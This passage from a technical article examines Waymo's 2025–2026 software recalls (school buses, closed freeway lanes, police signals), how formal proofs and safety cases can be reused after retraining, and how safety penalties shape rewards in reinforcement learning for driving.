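The staged rollout did not catch the fault. The August release was in broad use by mid-September, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. When NHTSA opened an investigation into the school-bus incidents, it said the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the cars covered roughly 15 million miles between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo counts 12 citations for this behaviour in that period, or about one for every 1.2 million miles. The fault must have occurred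 more often than that, since police can issue a citation only if somebody saw the car or a camera recorded it. Even so, a fault this rare can easily go unnoticed while only a small part of the fleet has the new version.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles. The fix stopped the system from prioritising moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. The Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December.

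By then the Austin school district had reported another violation. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year as of 1 December, two weeks after the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo on 20 November to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses, and said the company refused.

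Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

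Neither statement shows whether the update worked. The August release was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and the query came about 50 weeks after the fix. Even if weekly violations had fallen by three quarters, more would have occurred after the fix than before it. Waymo's clean period, on the other hand, includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

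The later violations may also have a different cause. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the August fault, while the school districts in Austin and Atlanta counted 26 illegal passes between them. The counts are not strictly comparable, because some of the 26 passes may not have led to citations, but the difference could mean there was a second fault. If so, the hotfix could have worked as designed and the cars could still have passed school buses illegally. NHTSA intends the query to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

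### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble on freeways began in Phoenix, where one car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026 and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo describes these events, and those of the following month, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced "operational mitigations" that improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them.

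On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction, this time by driving between the cones that marked the closure. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) describes a video of such a ride posted by a passenger, Elliot Slade. He wrote that the car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. A second video showed that a remote operator had taken over before this began, so the software may not have been solely at fault. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

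The company said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the car may perceive the cones correctly and still drive between them because it gives more weight to something else on the road, so better perception would not correct the fault.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human driver. The company installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down helps even if the first two changes fail, as long as the car has some sign of a construction zone. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved its methods for identifying planned closures in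 advance and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo's cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report. Press accounts put the return about a month later. On 29 July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described the return as just beginning. Waymo may have started without paying passengers, which would explain the difference.

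Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn, and the company listed the incidents in a second freeway recall, numbered 26E086. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* gives the same total of 11, and adds that on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents, Waymo had narrowed the limits within which its cars could drive to reduce this risk.

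California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the latest incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action. The department cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and a fourth that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The Burlingame incidents are probably the three entries of 9 November, although SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates a construction-zone entry to 5 November.

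Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. The new recall, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy. Until the remedy is ready, Waymo is keeping passengers off freeways but continuing to test there with trained staff behind the wheel. The pause was still in force on 30 November, when Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) covered it.

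On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another for a different fault in the same fleet. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo started to install a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Engineers could check the car's decision at that junction by replaying the recorded drive. They would have to vary the obstruction, the signal and how long the officer is out of sight to find out whether the car now retains an officer's signal in general.

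### A failed fix or a new fault?

A fix can fail to generalise, meaning that it works in the situations the engineers had in mind but not in others of the same kind. A rollback can cure a regression, but rolling back an incomplete fix would only bring back the original problem.

Waymo tied the school-bus fault to a particular release, and its recall covers only software from 20 August to 5 November 2025. The June freeway recall covers vehicles or systems dating from March 2022 to May 2026, and Waymo names no release in which that fault first appeared. The fault behind the spring entries therefore seems to have been there from the start. The April measures followed cases in which cars drove past signs at closed ramps, and they seem not to have generalised, because in May cars got in between cones.

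The autumn entries are harder to classify. Waymo's count starts on 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If no car entered a closed lane during the summer, a later release may have undone part of the June fix, which would be a regression. More freeway driving or more roadworks could also have exposed a gap that the June software had always had. If cars did enter closed lanes in the summer but Waymo did not count them, the fix was incomplete from the start. Only Waymo can tell these explanations apart, by running the June and October versions on the same recordings, as in the comparison of two pedestrian detectors described earlier.

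Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, blames Waymo's move to end-to-end learning. He told The Verge, in an interview reported by Clubic, that Waymo has stumbled over subtle details such as a gap between two cones since the change. He argues that a system that learns from examples can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting, which fits the events of 18 May well. But Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until late 2025, so there is no comparable public record for the older design. Waymo also says its current system is not purely end-to-end.

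All of these faults are more serious at higher speeds. Clubic notes that at 15 to 40 km/h a car can usually get out of a confusing situation by braking. At 100 km/h it needs much more room to stop, and it travels nearly 280 metres in the ten seconds that a remote operator might need to understand the scene and respond.

Software changes are only part of each remedy. In June Waymo changed its handling of planned closures and its remote assistance along with the driving system. In November it adjusted the cars' operating limits, then took them off freeways. If the entries stop after several changes made together, nobody outside the company can tell which one worked. Waymo also used restrictions for flooded roads. SFist reports that in May it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, two weeks after a recall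 for the same problem. Such a restriction narrows the operational design domain and leaves the fault in the software, but it takes effect much sooner than a new version.

### Incident counts and Waymo's crash record

Whether eleven entries is a lot depends on how many construction zones the cars encountered. In May, Waymo said that its vehicles safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If that figure still held in the autumn, they passed about 370,000 zones between 1 October and 6 November, and the eight entries in that period amount to about one per 46,000 zones. But the 10,000 presumably includes roadworks on city streets, where most of the fleet drives. The entries were all on freeways, so the rate per freeway closure must have been higher, perhaps much higher.

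Nor does the absence of collisions prove that the entries were harmless. Waymo reported no crashes or injuries in the 11 autumn cases. By the same reasoning as for miles without a death, 11 entries without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/11} \approx 0.24$$

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the 11 events as independent, though three happened on the same day and perhaps at the same place. The people at risk include road workers on foot, who would probably die if a car hit them at freeway speed.

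Waymo often responds to criticism by citing its overall crash record. When NHTSA widened its school-bus investigation in December 2025, the company told CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* cites Waymo's published estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, 83% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

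These are the company's own comparisons, but Understanding AI checked them against the crash reports. It examined 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 in which somebody was hurt or an airbag went off. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, somebody crashed into a moving one. Understanding AI concluded that Waymo could have prevented few of the 78 crashes and that the company's claims were plausible. But it relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes and did not recalculate the crash rates for human drivers.

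The mistakes they found were mostly of excessive caution. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US Route 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane because it could not continue. About two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

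This record is good evidence that the fleet as a whole injured fewer people per mile, over the period measured, than human drivers would have. It also gives Waymo a reasonable argument against taking all its cars off city streets because of one fault, since many of its passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But it is weak evidence about the freeway updates. The estimates stop at the end of 2025, weeks after Waymo opened freeways to the public and months before the first recall over construction zones, so nearly all the miles in them were driven on other roads and with earlier software. A fault that has not yet caused a crash also does not appear in crash statistics. To judge whether an update has worked, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars entered per thousand they encountered on freeways, for each version of the software.

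## Can a proof or a safety argument be reused after retraining?

Running the old and new software on the same recordings reveals regressions only in situations that some car has already recorded. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs no car has encountered. Producing such proofs, called formal verification, is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse part of the work after retraining. They have also looked for ways to reuse parts of safety cases, which are safety arguments made mostly in words.

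### What a verifier proves

Let $f$ be the network, $D_{\text{in}}$ the set of inputs to cover and $D_{\text{out}}$ the set of safe outputs. The verifier, a computer program, has to prove that

$$\forall x \in D_{\text{in}}: \; f(x) \in D_{\text{out}}$$

where $\forall$ means "for every". For a network that steers, $D_{\text{in}}$ might contain every combination of lane position, heading and speed within stated ranges, and $D_{\text{out}}$ every steering command between −1.0 and 1.0. No amount of testing can settle this, because $D_{\text{in}}$ contains infinitely many inputs. Instead, the verifier goes through the network layer by layer and works out a range that is certain to contain every value each neuron can produce. (A neuron is the part of a layer that computes one number.)

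Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, give a small example. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

$$n_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 2x_2), \quad n_2 = \max(0,\, -2x_1 + x_2), \quad n_3 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

and a neuron in the second layer computes $n_4 = \max(0,\, 2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3)$. Neither $n_1$ nor $n_2$ can exceed 3, and $n_3$ is never negative, so $n_4$ lies between 0 and 12. If the remaining layers give a safe output for every value in that range, the proof is complete.

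The true maximum of $n_4$ is only 6, because $n_1$ and $n_2$ can never both be 3. Making $n_1$ large requires a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, while making $n_2$ large requires the opposite. The verifier does not account for this connection. Its ranges always contain the true values, but they tend to get looser with every layer, and in a deep network they can become too loose to prove a true property.

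For each neuron, an exact method has to consider both the case where the sum inside it is positive and passes through and the case where the sum is negative and becomes zero. With 300 neurons there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large network. All the ranges also depend on the weights, so after retraining a standard verifier starts again from the first layer, however little the weights have changed.

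### Conditions for keeping an old proof

Cheng, of the car-parts supplier DENSO, and Yan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, looked for conditions under which engineers can avoid this. They considered fine-tuning, which is further training in steps so small that the parameters hardly move. They also considered a larger input set, which engineers need once cars have met inputs outside $D_{\text{in}}$. Each condition is sufficient to prove the property but not necessary, so if none holds, the property may still be true but needs a different proof.

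Their main idea is to store the ranges from the old proof, which they call state abstractions and write as $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n$. After fine-tuning, the verifier takes each new layer $g'_{i+1}$ and checks that

$$\forall x_i \in S_i: \; g'_{i+1}(x_i) \in S_{i+1}$$

It also checks that the new first layer maps every input into $S_1$ and that the last layer's outputs fall in $D_{\text{out}}$. If every check succeeds, the property holds for the new network. Each check involves a single layer, and several computers can run the checks at the same time.

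Suppose fine-tuning changes the first neuron of the example to $n_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 2.1x_2)$. Now $n_1$ can reach 3.1, which is outside its stored range of 0 to 3, so the check on the first layer fails. Cheng and Yan therefore also allow checks on blocks of several layers. An exact calculation over both layers shows that $n_4$ still never exceeds 6, well inside its stored range of 0 to 12, so the rest of the old proof still applies. Using longer blocks can allow for larger changes, but the checks take longer.

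If a block also fails, the verifier can widen the range that caused the failure, carry the wider range forward, and check whether a later layer brings the values back inside a stored range. In the worst case, no later layer does, and the verifier has to redo the whole proof.

The same method works for a larger input set. If both inputs may go up to 1.1, the layer-by-layer estimate for $n_4$ rises to 12.4, which is too high to show that the old proof still applies. But the exact maximum is 6.2, so the old proof also covers the new inputs.

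When the input set grows, Cheng and Yan also use the Lipschitz constant, a number $\ell$ that limits how fast the output can change: $|f(x) - f(y)| \le \ell\,|x - y|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. If every added input lies within a distance $\kappa$ of an old one, the output can go at most $\ell\kappa$ beyond its old range.

A third option applies when engineers proved the property with a network abstraction, a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the real one. To reuse the proof after retraining, they only have to show that the simpler network's outputs still include all those of the retrained network.

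A wide stored range accepts more retrained versions but is harder to prove safe. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off in a related setting, where a verifier reuses ranges between different questions about the same network. A range wide enough to serve many questions contains more neurons whose sums could be either negative or positive, which makes the proof harder because the verifier must allow for both outcomes. When few neurons behaved the same way across the questions, reuse was unlikely to save any time and sometimes made verification slower.

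### A worked example with a steering limit

Suppose engineers have proved that a network's steering output stays between −0.8 and 0.8 for every input in $D_{\text{in}}$, and the safety limit is 1.0. They retrain the network and then prove that the old and new outputs never differ by more than 0.15 on those inputs. For the new network $f'$,

$$|f'(x)| \le |f(x)| + |f'(x) - f(x)| \le 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95$$

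and the property survives. If they can only prove that the outputs differ by at most 0.25, the sum is 1.05 and the result is undecided. The new network has not failed, because the largest difference may occur at an input where the old output was close to zero. To disprove the property, someone has to find an actual input that produces an output beyond 1.0. The engineers could look for one, try to prove a smaller difference, or verify the new network from scratch.

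The figure of 0.15 must be proved, because the largest difference in a million recorded drives could be smaller than the true maximum. Differential verification is designed for this kind of task, and it directly analyzes the difference between two versions of a network. *Revisiting Differential Verification* describes its use for networks that developers have pruned (made smaller by removing weights) and perhaps retrained.

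Such differences add up over several updates. If the next version may differ from this one by another 0.15, the bound becomes 1.10 and the proof no longer works. Engineers should therefore compare each version with the last one they verified in full. Stored ranges avoid this problem because every version must fit inside the same ranges.

Now suppose the engineers keep the old network but add inputs up to 0.03 outside $D_{\text{in}}$. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 4, the output can grow by at most $4 \times 0.03 = 0.12$, to 0.92, which is still safe. The same argument covers inputs up to 0.05 outside. If the engineers both retrain the network and add the inputs up to 0.03 outside, they need a Lipschitz constant for the new network. Even if that is also 4, the bound is $0.95 + 0.12 = 1.07$, which leaves it undecided whether the network is safe.

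Even a complete proof of this property shows little about how well the car drives, because a network that steers straight ahead at every bend also satisfies the property.

### The model-car experiment

Cheng and Yan tried their method on a vehicle one tenth the size of a car. Its network took a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and produced a number between 0 and 1 for how far across the image the next point to drive towards was. They first trained the network on ordinary photographs, then replaced its last layer and trained it on labelled pictures of a race track.

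Available verifiers could not handle the whole network, so Cheng and Yan verified only the part after the convolutional layers, which extract visual features from the image. For this part, $D_{\text{in}}$ was a range for each feature, from its lowest to its highest value over all their pictures, plus a margin. As the vehicle drove round the track, a monitor recorded any image whose features fell outside the ranges, and they enlarged $D_{\text{in}}$ to include those features. They also fine-tuned the network four times in succession, keeping the convolutional layers fixed.

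The property held in every case. For the enlarged input sets, checking it took 0.16% to 5.27% as long as the original proof. For the fine-tuned networks, it took 4% to 9% as long in three cases and 37.5% in the fourth, where the original proof had been quick. The fine-tuning times are for only the slowest of several checks run in parallel, so the saving in total computation was smaller.

These savings depend on keeping the convolutional layers fixed. If engineers retrain those layers too, the same image produces different feature values, and $D_{\text{in}}$ has to be recorded again. The proof also starts from the features rather than the scene, so if the convolutional layers give an image of a left-hand bend the features of a right-hand one, the rest of the network can satisfy the property and still send the vehicle the wrong way.

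### Reusing the old proof's case splits

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse case splits rather than ranges. Their tool, IVAN, works with verifiers that combine estimates with such splits. When an estimate is too loose to show whether a property holds, the verifier picks a neuron and considers two cases, one where the sum inside it is negative and one where it is not. The neuron's behaviour is simple within each case, so the estimates become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

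In the paper's example, a network with four such neurons must keep its output above −14. The verifier needs four splits and nine estimates, and ends with five cases that together cover all inputs. When the weights change, IVAN can start from those five cases and needs only five estimates. It can also remove a split that helped little in the old proof. This leaves three cases, and three estimates are enough to prove the property for the new network.

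IVAN does not require any result about the old network to still hold. The final cases cover every input whatever the weights are, so proving all of them on the new network proves the property. If the network has changed a lot, the old splits suit it poorly and IVAN has to add more, which takes time but does not make the proof less reliable. The new network must have the same layout as the old one. Elsaleh and colleagues' method instead stores combinations of neuron states that the verifier has found impossible. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster, but the stored combinations can be reused only for stricter questions about the same network, since retraining can make an impossible combination possible.

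Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on image classifiers, checking for robustness to small disturbances of a picture. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting again. It was 3.8 times as fast on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

In these tests, the researchers updated the networks by rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits, as developers do to make a network run faster, rather than by retraining on new data. Across five image networks, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast after rounding to 16 bits, but only 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast after rounding to 8 bits. Retraining on a new kind of scene can change the weights much more, so the speedup may be smaller for a car company's updates.

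For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues calculated how far the weights can move before the old splits might stop being enough. In simplified form, the total change $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) must satisfy

$$\delta \le \frac{m}{\lVert C \rVert \, \eta}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, $\eta$ is the greatest possible length of the list of numbers entering the last layer, and $C$ contains the coefficients in the property. In the steering example the margin is 0.2. With $\lVert C \rVert = 1$ and $\eta = 10$, the last layer's weights can change by 0.02 in total.

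### How large the networks are

IVAN's test networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons, and later work has still not tested networks that drive cars. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Olive, a successor to IVAN, on 1,445 problems involving 15 pruned or rounded networks. Olive begins with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It was clearly faster than IVAN when the property was false and about equally fast when it was true, so a developer would learn sooner that an update had broken something. In their 2026 study, Das and colleagues used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, or 1,400 in total. Their improved method was on average 1.13 times as fast as earlier reuse of stored ranges.

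All these image networks classify pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, while a frame of high-definition video has more than 6 million. A speed-up of two or three times is far too small to make up for that difference. Formal proofs are more realistic for a small control network that receives only a few measurements, such as the gap to the car ahead and both cars' speeds.

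### Certifying a region of parameters in advance

Another approach is to settle before retraining which changes are acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region $T$ around the current parameters in which every network meets a requirement:

$$\forall \theta' \in T: \; \text{average error of } f_{\theta'} \text{ on the old task} \le \delta$$

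where $\delta$ is now the highest acceptable error. In the simplest version, $T$ is an interval for each parameter. Engineers can then retrain on any data with any method. If the new parameters lie outside $T$, the algorithm moves them to the nearest point inside it. For a series of tasks, they have to stay in the region where all the intervals overlap.

This method could in principle suit online learning, because a car can quickly check whether a parameter is inside an interval but could hardly run a verifier after every training step. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several language tasks, it prevented forgetting at least as well as the usual techniques that offer no guarantee. The guarantee does not cover the new task, and a small $T$ may contain no network that has learned that task.

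The guarantee also concerns an average, so a region certified for a detection rate of at least 95% could contain the newer of the two pedestrian detectors compared earlier, despite its regressions. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability because the researchers estimate that average from a sample.

### Safety arguments in words: AMLAS

Most perception requirements have no formula to prove, so a larger verifier would not help, and developers have to support them with statistics and reasoning. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, organises this work into six stages, each with a template for its part of the safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that detects stop signs as its example.

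The first stage defines what the component does, where the car operates, and what the rest of the vehicle needs from the component. The researchers derive three safety requirements from these definitions. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. The detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

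The second stage turns these requirements into a target that engineers can use in training. Here the target is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The detector must reach this score across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign damage and obstruction. To justify the target, the developer must show that a detector that reaches it also meets the three original requirements.

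In the third stage, the developer shows that the data are relevant to the car's surroundings, accurately labelled, balanced and complete. In the fourth, the developer chooses and trains the model, and in the fifth, tests it on pictures not used in training. In the last stage, the developer checks whether the component still meets its requirements inside the real vehicle.

Each claim in the resulting argument comes with its evidence, assumptions and the conditions under which it applies, so a reader can see where the argument is weak. The 95% requirement, for instance, may be less strict than it looks. A car has many chances to detect each sign because it sees the sign in many frames, but the misses may not be independent. A detector could meet the requirement on average and still miss one sticker-covered sign in every frame.

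### What survives when the detector is retrained

Under current practice, developers would repeat the whole AMLAS process after every retraining, according to *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, also from York, propose transfer assurance, in which the developer keeps some parts of the safety case and reassesses the others. The method covers only offline retraining and has three steps.

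First, before the component goes into service, the developer goes through the assumptions in the safety case and builds monitors to detect when they stop being true. If a sign detector has been shown to work only up to a certain density of fog, a moisture sensor can warn when the fog is denser. Satellite positioning can expose false detections, since a 30 mph sign detected on a British motorway is probably a mistake. A rising number of emergency stops may also point to a problem.

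The second step starts when a monitor gives a warning or a developer wants to improve the model. People who know the safety case assess which of its claims the change affects, and record their reasons in a report. The operator may restrict where the car drives instead of retraining the model, as Waymo did with freeways. If the developer does retrain, Picardi and colleagues want engineers to plan the training and the new evidence together, so that they choose a form of retraining that leaves more of the safety case intact.

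In the third step, the developer retrains the model, repeats the affected parts of AMLAS and revises the monitors. Picardi and colleagues do not discuss the six stages individually. The table shows how their approach would apply to the stop-sign detector after retraining on pictures of snow-covered signs.

| AMLAS stage | What can stay | What needs new evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | The detector's role and its three safety requirements, if the car and its roads stay the same | The 80-metre distance, if the car will drive faster |
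| 2. Requirements | The required score and its justification | A requirement for snow |
| 3. Data | Checks on the labels of old pictures | Labels of new pictures; balance and completeness of the combined set |
| 4. Training | The reasons for choosing this type of network | The record of the new training |
| 5. Verification | Test pictures that engineers have not used in training or to choose the update | All test results |
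| 6. Deployment | Facts about cameras, computer and connections | The new detector's behaviour in the vehicle |

The 80-metre requirement could become too weak without being changed. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, a car needs 78 metres to stop from 100 km/h but 93 metres from 110 km/h. If an update also allowed the car onto faster roads, 80 metres would no longer be enough, however reliably the detector met the requirement.

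The claims that still hold after retraining are mostly about the task, the car and the old data. The developer has to measure nearly everything about how well the detector works again, but can reuse the labelled test pictures and rerun the tests automatically. Evidence from driving is much more expensive to replace, and the old version's miles count towards the new one only under the statistical assumptions described earlier.

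Picardi and colleagues hope to save more work by freezing part of the network, since the developer may not need new evidence about unchanged layers. This works for claims about the frozen layers. In the model-car experiment, the fixed convolutional layers gave the same feature values for the same picture, so Cheng and Yan could keep the input ranges for the layers that follow. Claims about the network's output still need new evidence, as Li and colleagues found with their mostly frozen planner.

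When Picardi and colleagues proposed transfer assurance, they had not yet tried it on a real system. They acknowledged that they had no strategy for assuring only part of a model that learns incrementally. There was also no guidance on whether a developer whose detector does badly on one kind of sign should collect new data, relabel the old data or restrict where the car may drive.

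## Can a reward that includes safety make a learning driver safe?

Marko and colleagues' first idea for components that keep learning is to build safety objectives into the reward used in reinforcement learning. Proofs and safety cases assess a network after training, but this reward would favour safe behaviour from the start. Engineers could use the same reward each time they retrained the driving policy.

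### What the penalty weight does

A simple driving reward for one time step is

$$r_t = \text{progress}_t - C\cdot\text{crash}_t - w\cdot\text{offroad}_t$$

where progress might be the metres covered along the route, and the other two quantities are 1 if the event happens in that step and 0 if it does not. The designers choose the weights $C$ and $w$. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of this kind in a simulator called GPUDrive, with the larger one for collisions. The simulator removes a car that has crashed, so the penalty applies only once, but the car also loses any reward it could have earned later.

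The weight works as an exchange rate between progress and crashes. Suppose that a successful overtake earns 1, a crash costs $C$, and staying behind earns nothing. If overtaking leads to a crash with probability $p$, it earns $(1-p) - pC$ on average, which is more than nothing whenever

$$p < \frac{1}{1+C}$$

With $C = 100$, the threshold is about 1%. A learner that maximizes this reward will overtake when the crash risk is 0.9%, and if it does so ten times a day, it will crash about once every 11 days. Lowering the threshold to one in a million requires a $C$ of about a million.

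Discounting weakens the penalty further. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the car makes ten decisions a second, the penalty for a crash ten seconds ahead shrinks to 37% of its full value.

### Why a very large penalty makes learning hard

An untrained driver crashes in most of its attempts. Even if only half of them fail and $C$ is 100, an attempt earns −49.5 on average, while standing still earns 0. The learner soon learns to stand still, and then gathers no experience from which to improve. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a conservative local optimum, where every small change to the policy makes the result worse, although a much better policy exists.

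Later in training, the problem is noise in the average reward. Suppose the learner crashes in one overtake out of 1,000 and $C$ is 10,000. Overtaking then earns about −9 on average, but a batch of 1,000 overtakes has a 37% chance of containing no crash, in which case the batch's average is +1. The learner therefore needs much larger batches to learn reliably that staying behind is better.

The usable range of penalty weights can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran well but spent a lot of time outside the safe area. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

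Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its full value as the driving improves. The first approach has become common. *DriveDPO* (2025) lists several systems that learn to imitate human drivers before reinforcement learning refines them.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

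Designers can also add rewards that guide the learner towards good behaviour, which specialists call reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. It could be high when the car has plenty of room and low when it is close behind another vehicle. When the car moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the learner receives the extra reward

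$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a drive of $T$ steps, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a drive can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends solely on where the car started, so every policy's average return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

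In the overtaking example, the car loses potential as it closes up behind a lorry and regains it after passing. The extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ even if the car crashes. With $C = 100$ and a crash risk of 0.5%, overtaking is therefore the best choice with or without shaping. Shaping cannot make an unsafe optimum safe, but it can speed up the learning of safe behaviour because the learner gets a signal when the gap shrinks, before any crash.

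Many learners keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that has no shaping but starts with estimates based on the potential. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which experience can correct.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that are harmless in a given task.) A safety penalty must be a change that can alter which policy is best, since it is meant to stop the risky overtake from being the best choice. When Marko and colleagues write of shaping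 the reward with safety objectives, they must mean "shaping" in a looser sense that includes such changes. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee here, and the result depends on how well the designers choose the penalty.

### How well researchers have chosen

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and closely examined the rewards in 10 of them. Four of their eight checks identify faults: unsafe reward shaping, a ranking of drives that people would disagree with, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a learner can exploit. The other four detect warning signs, such as an outcome that the reward omits or counts twice.

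| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Does the reward encourage a style of driving as well as good outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 publications, arguably in 2 more |
| Does a crash halfway through the trip score better than staying parked? | Yes for 7 of 9 rewards |
| Does the reward favour driving over parking at a drunk teenager's crash rate? | Yes for 9 of 9 rewards |
| Did the researchers tune the reward by trial and error? | Yes for all 8 publications whose authors described their process |
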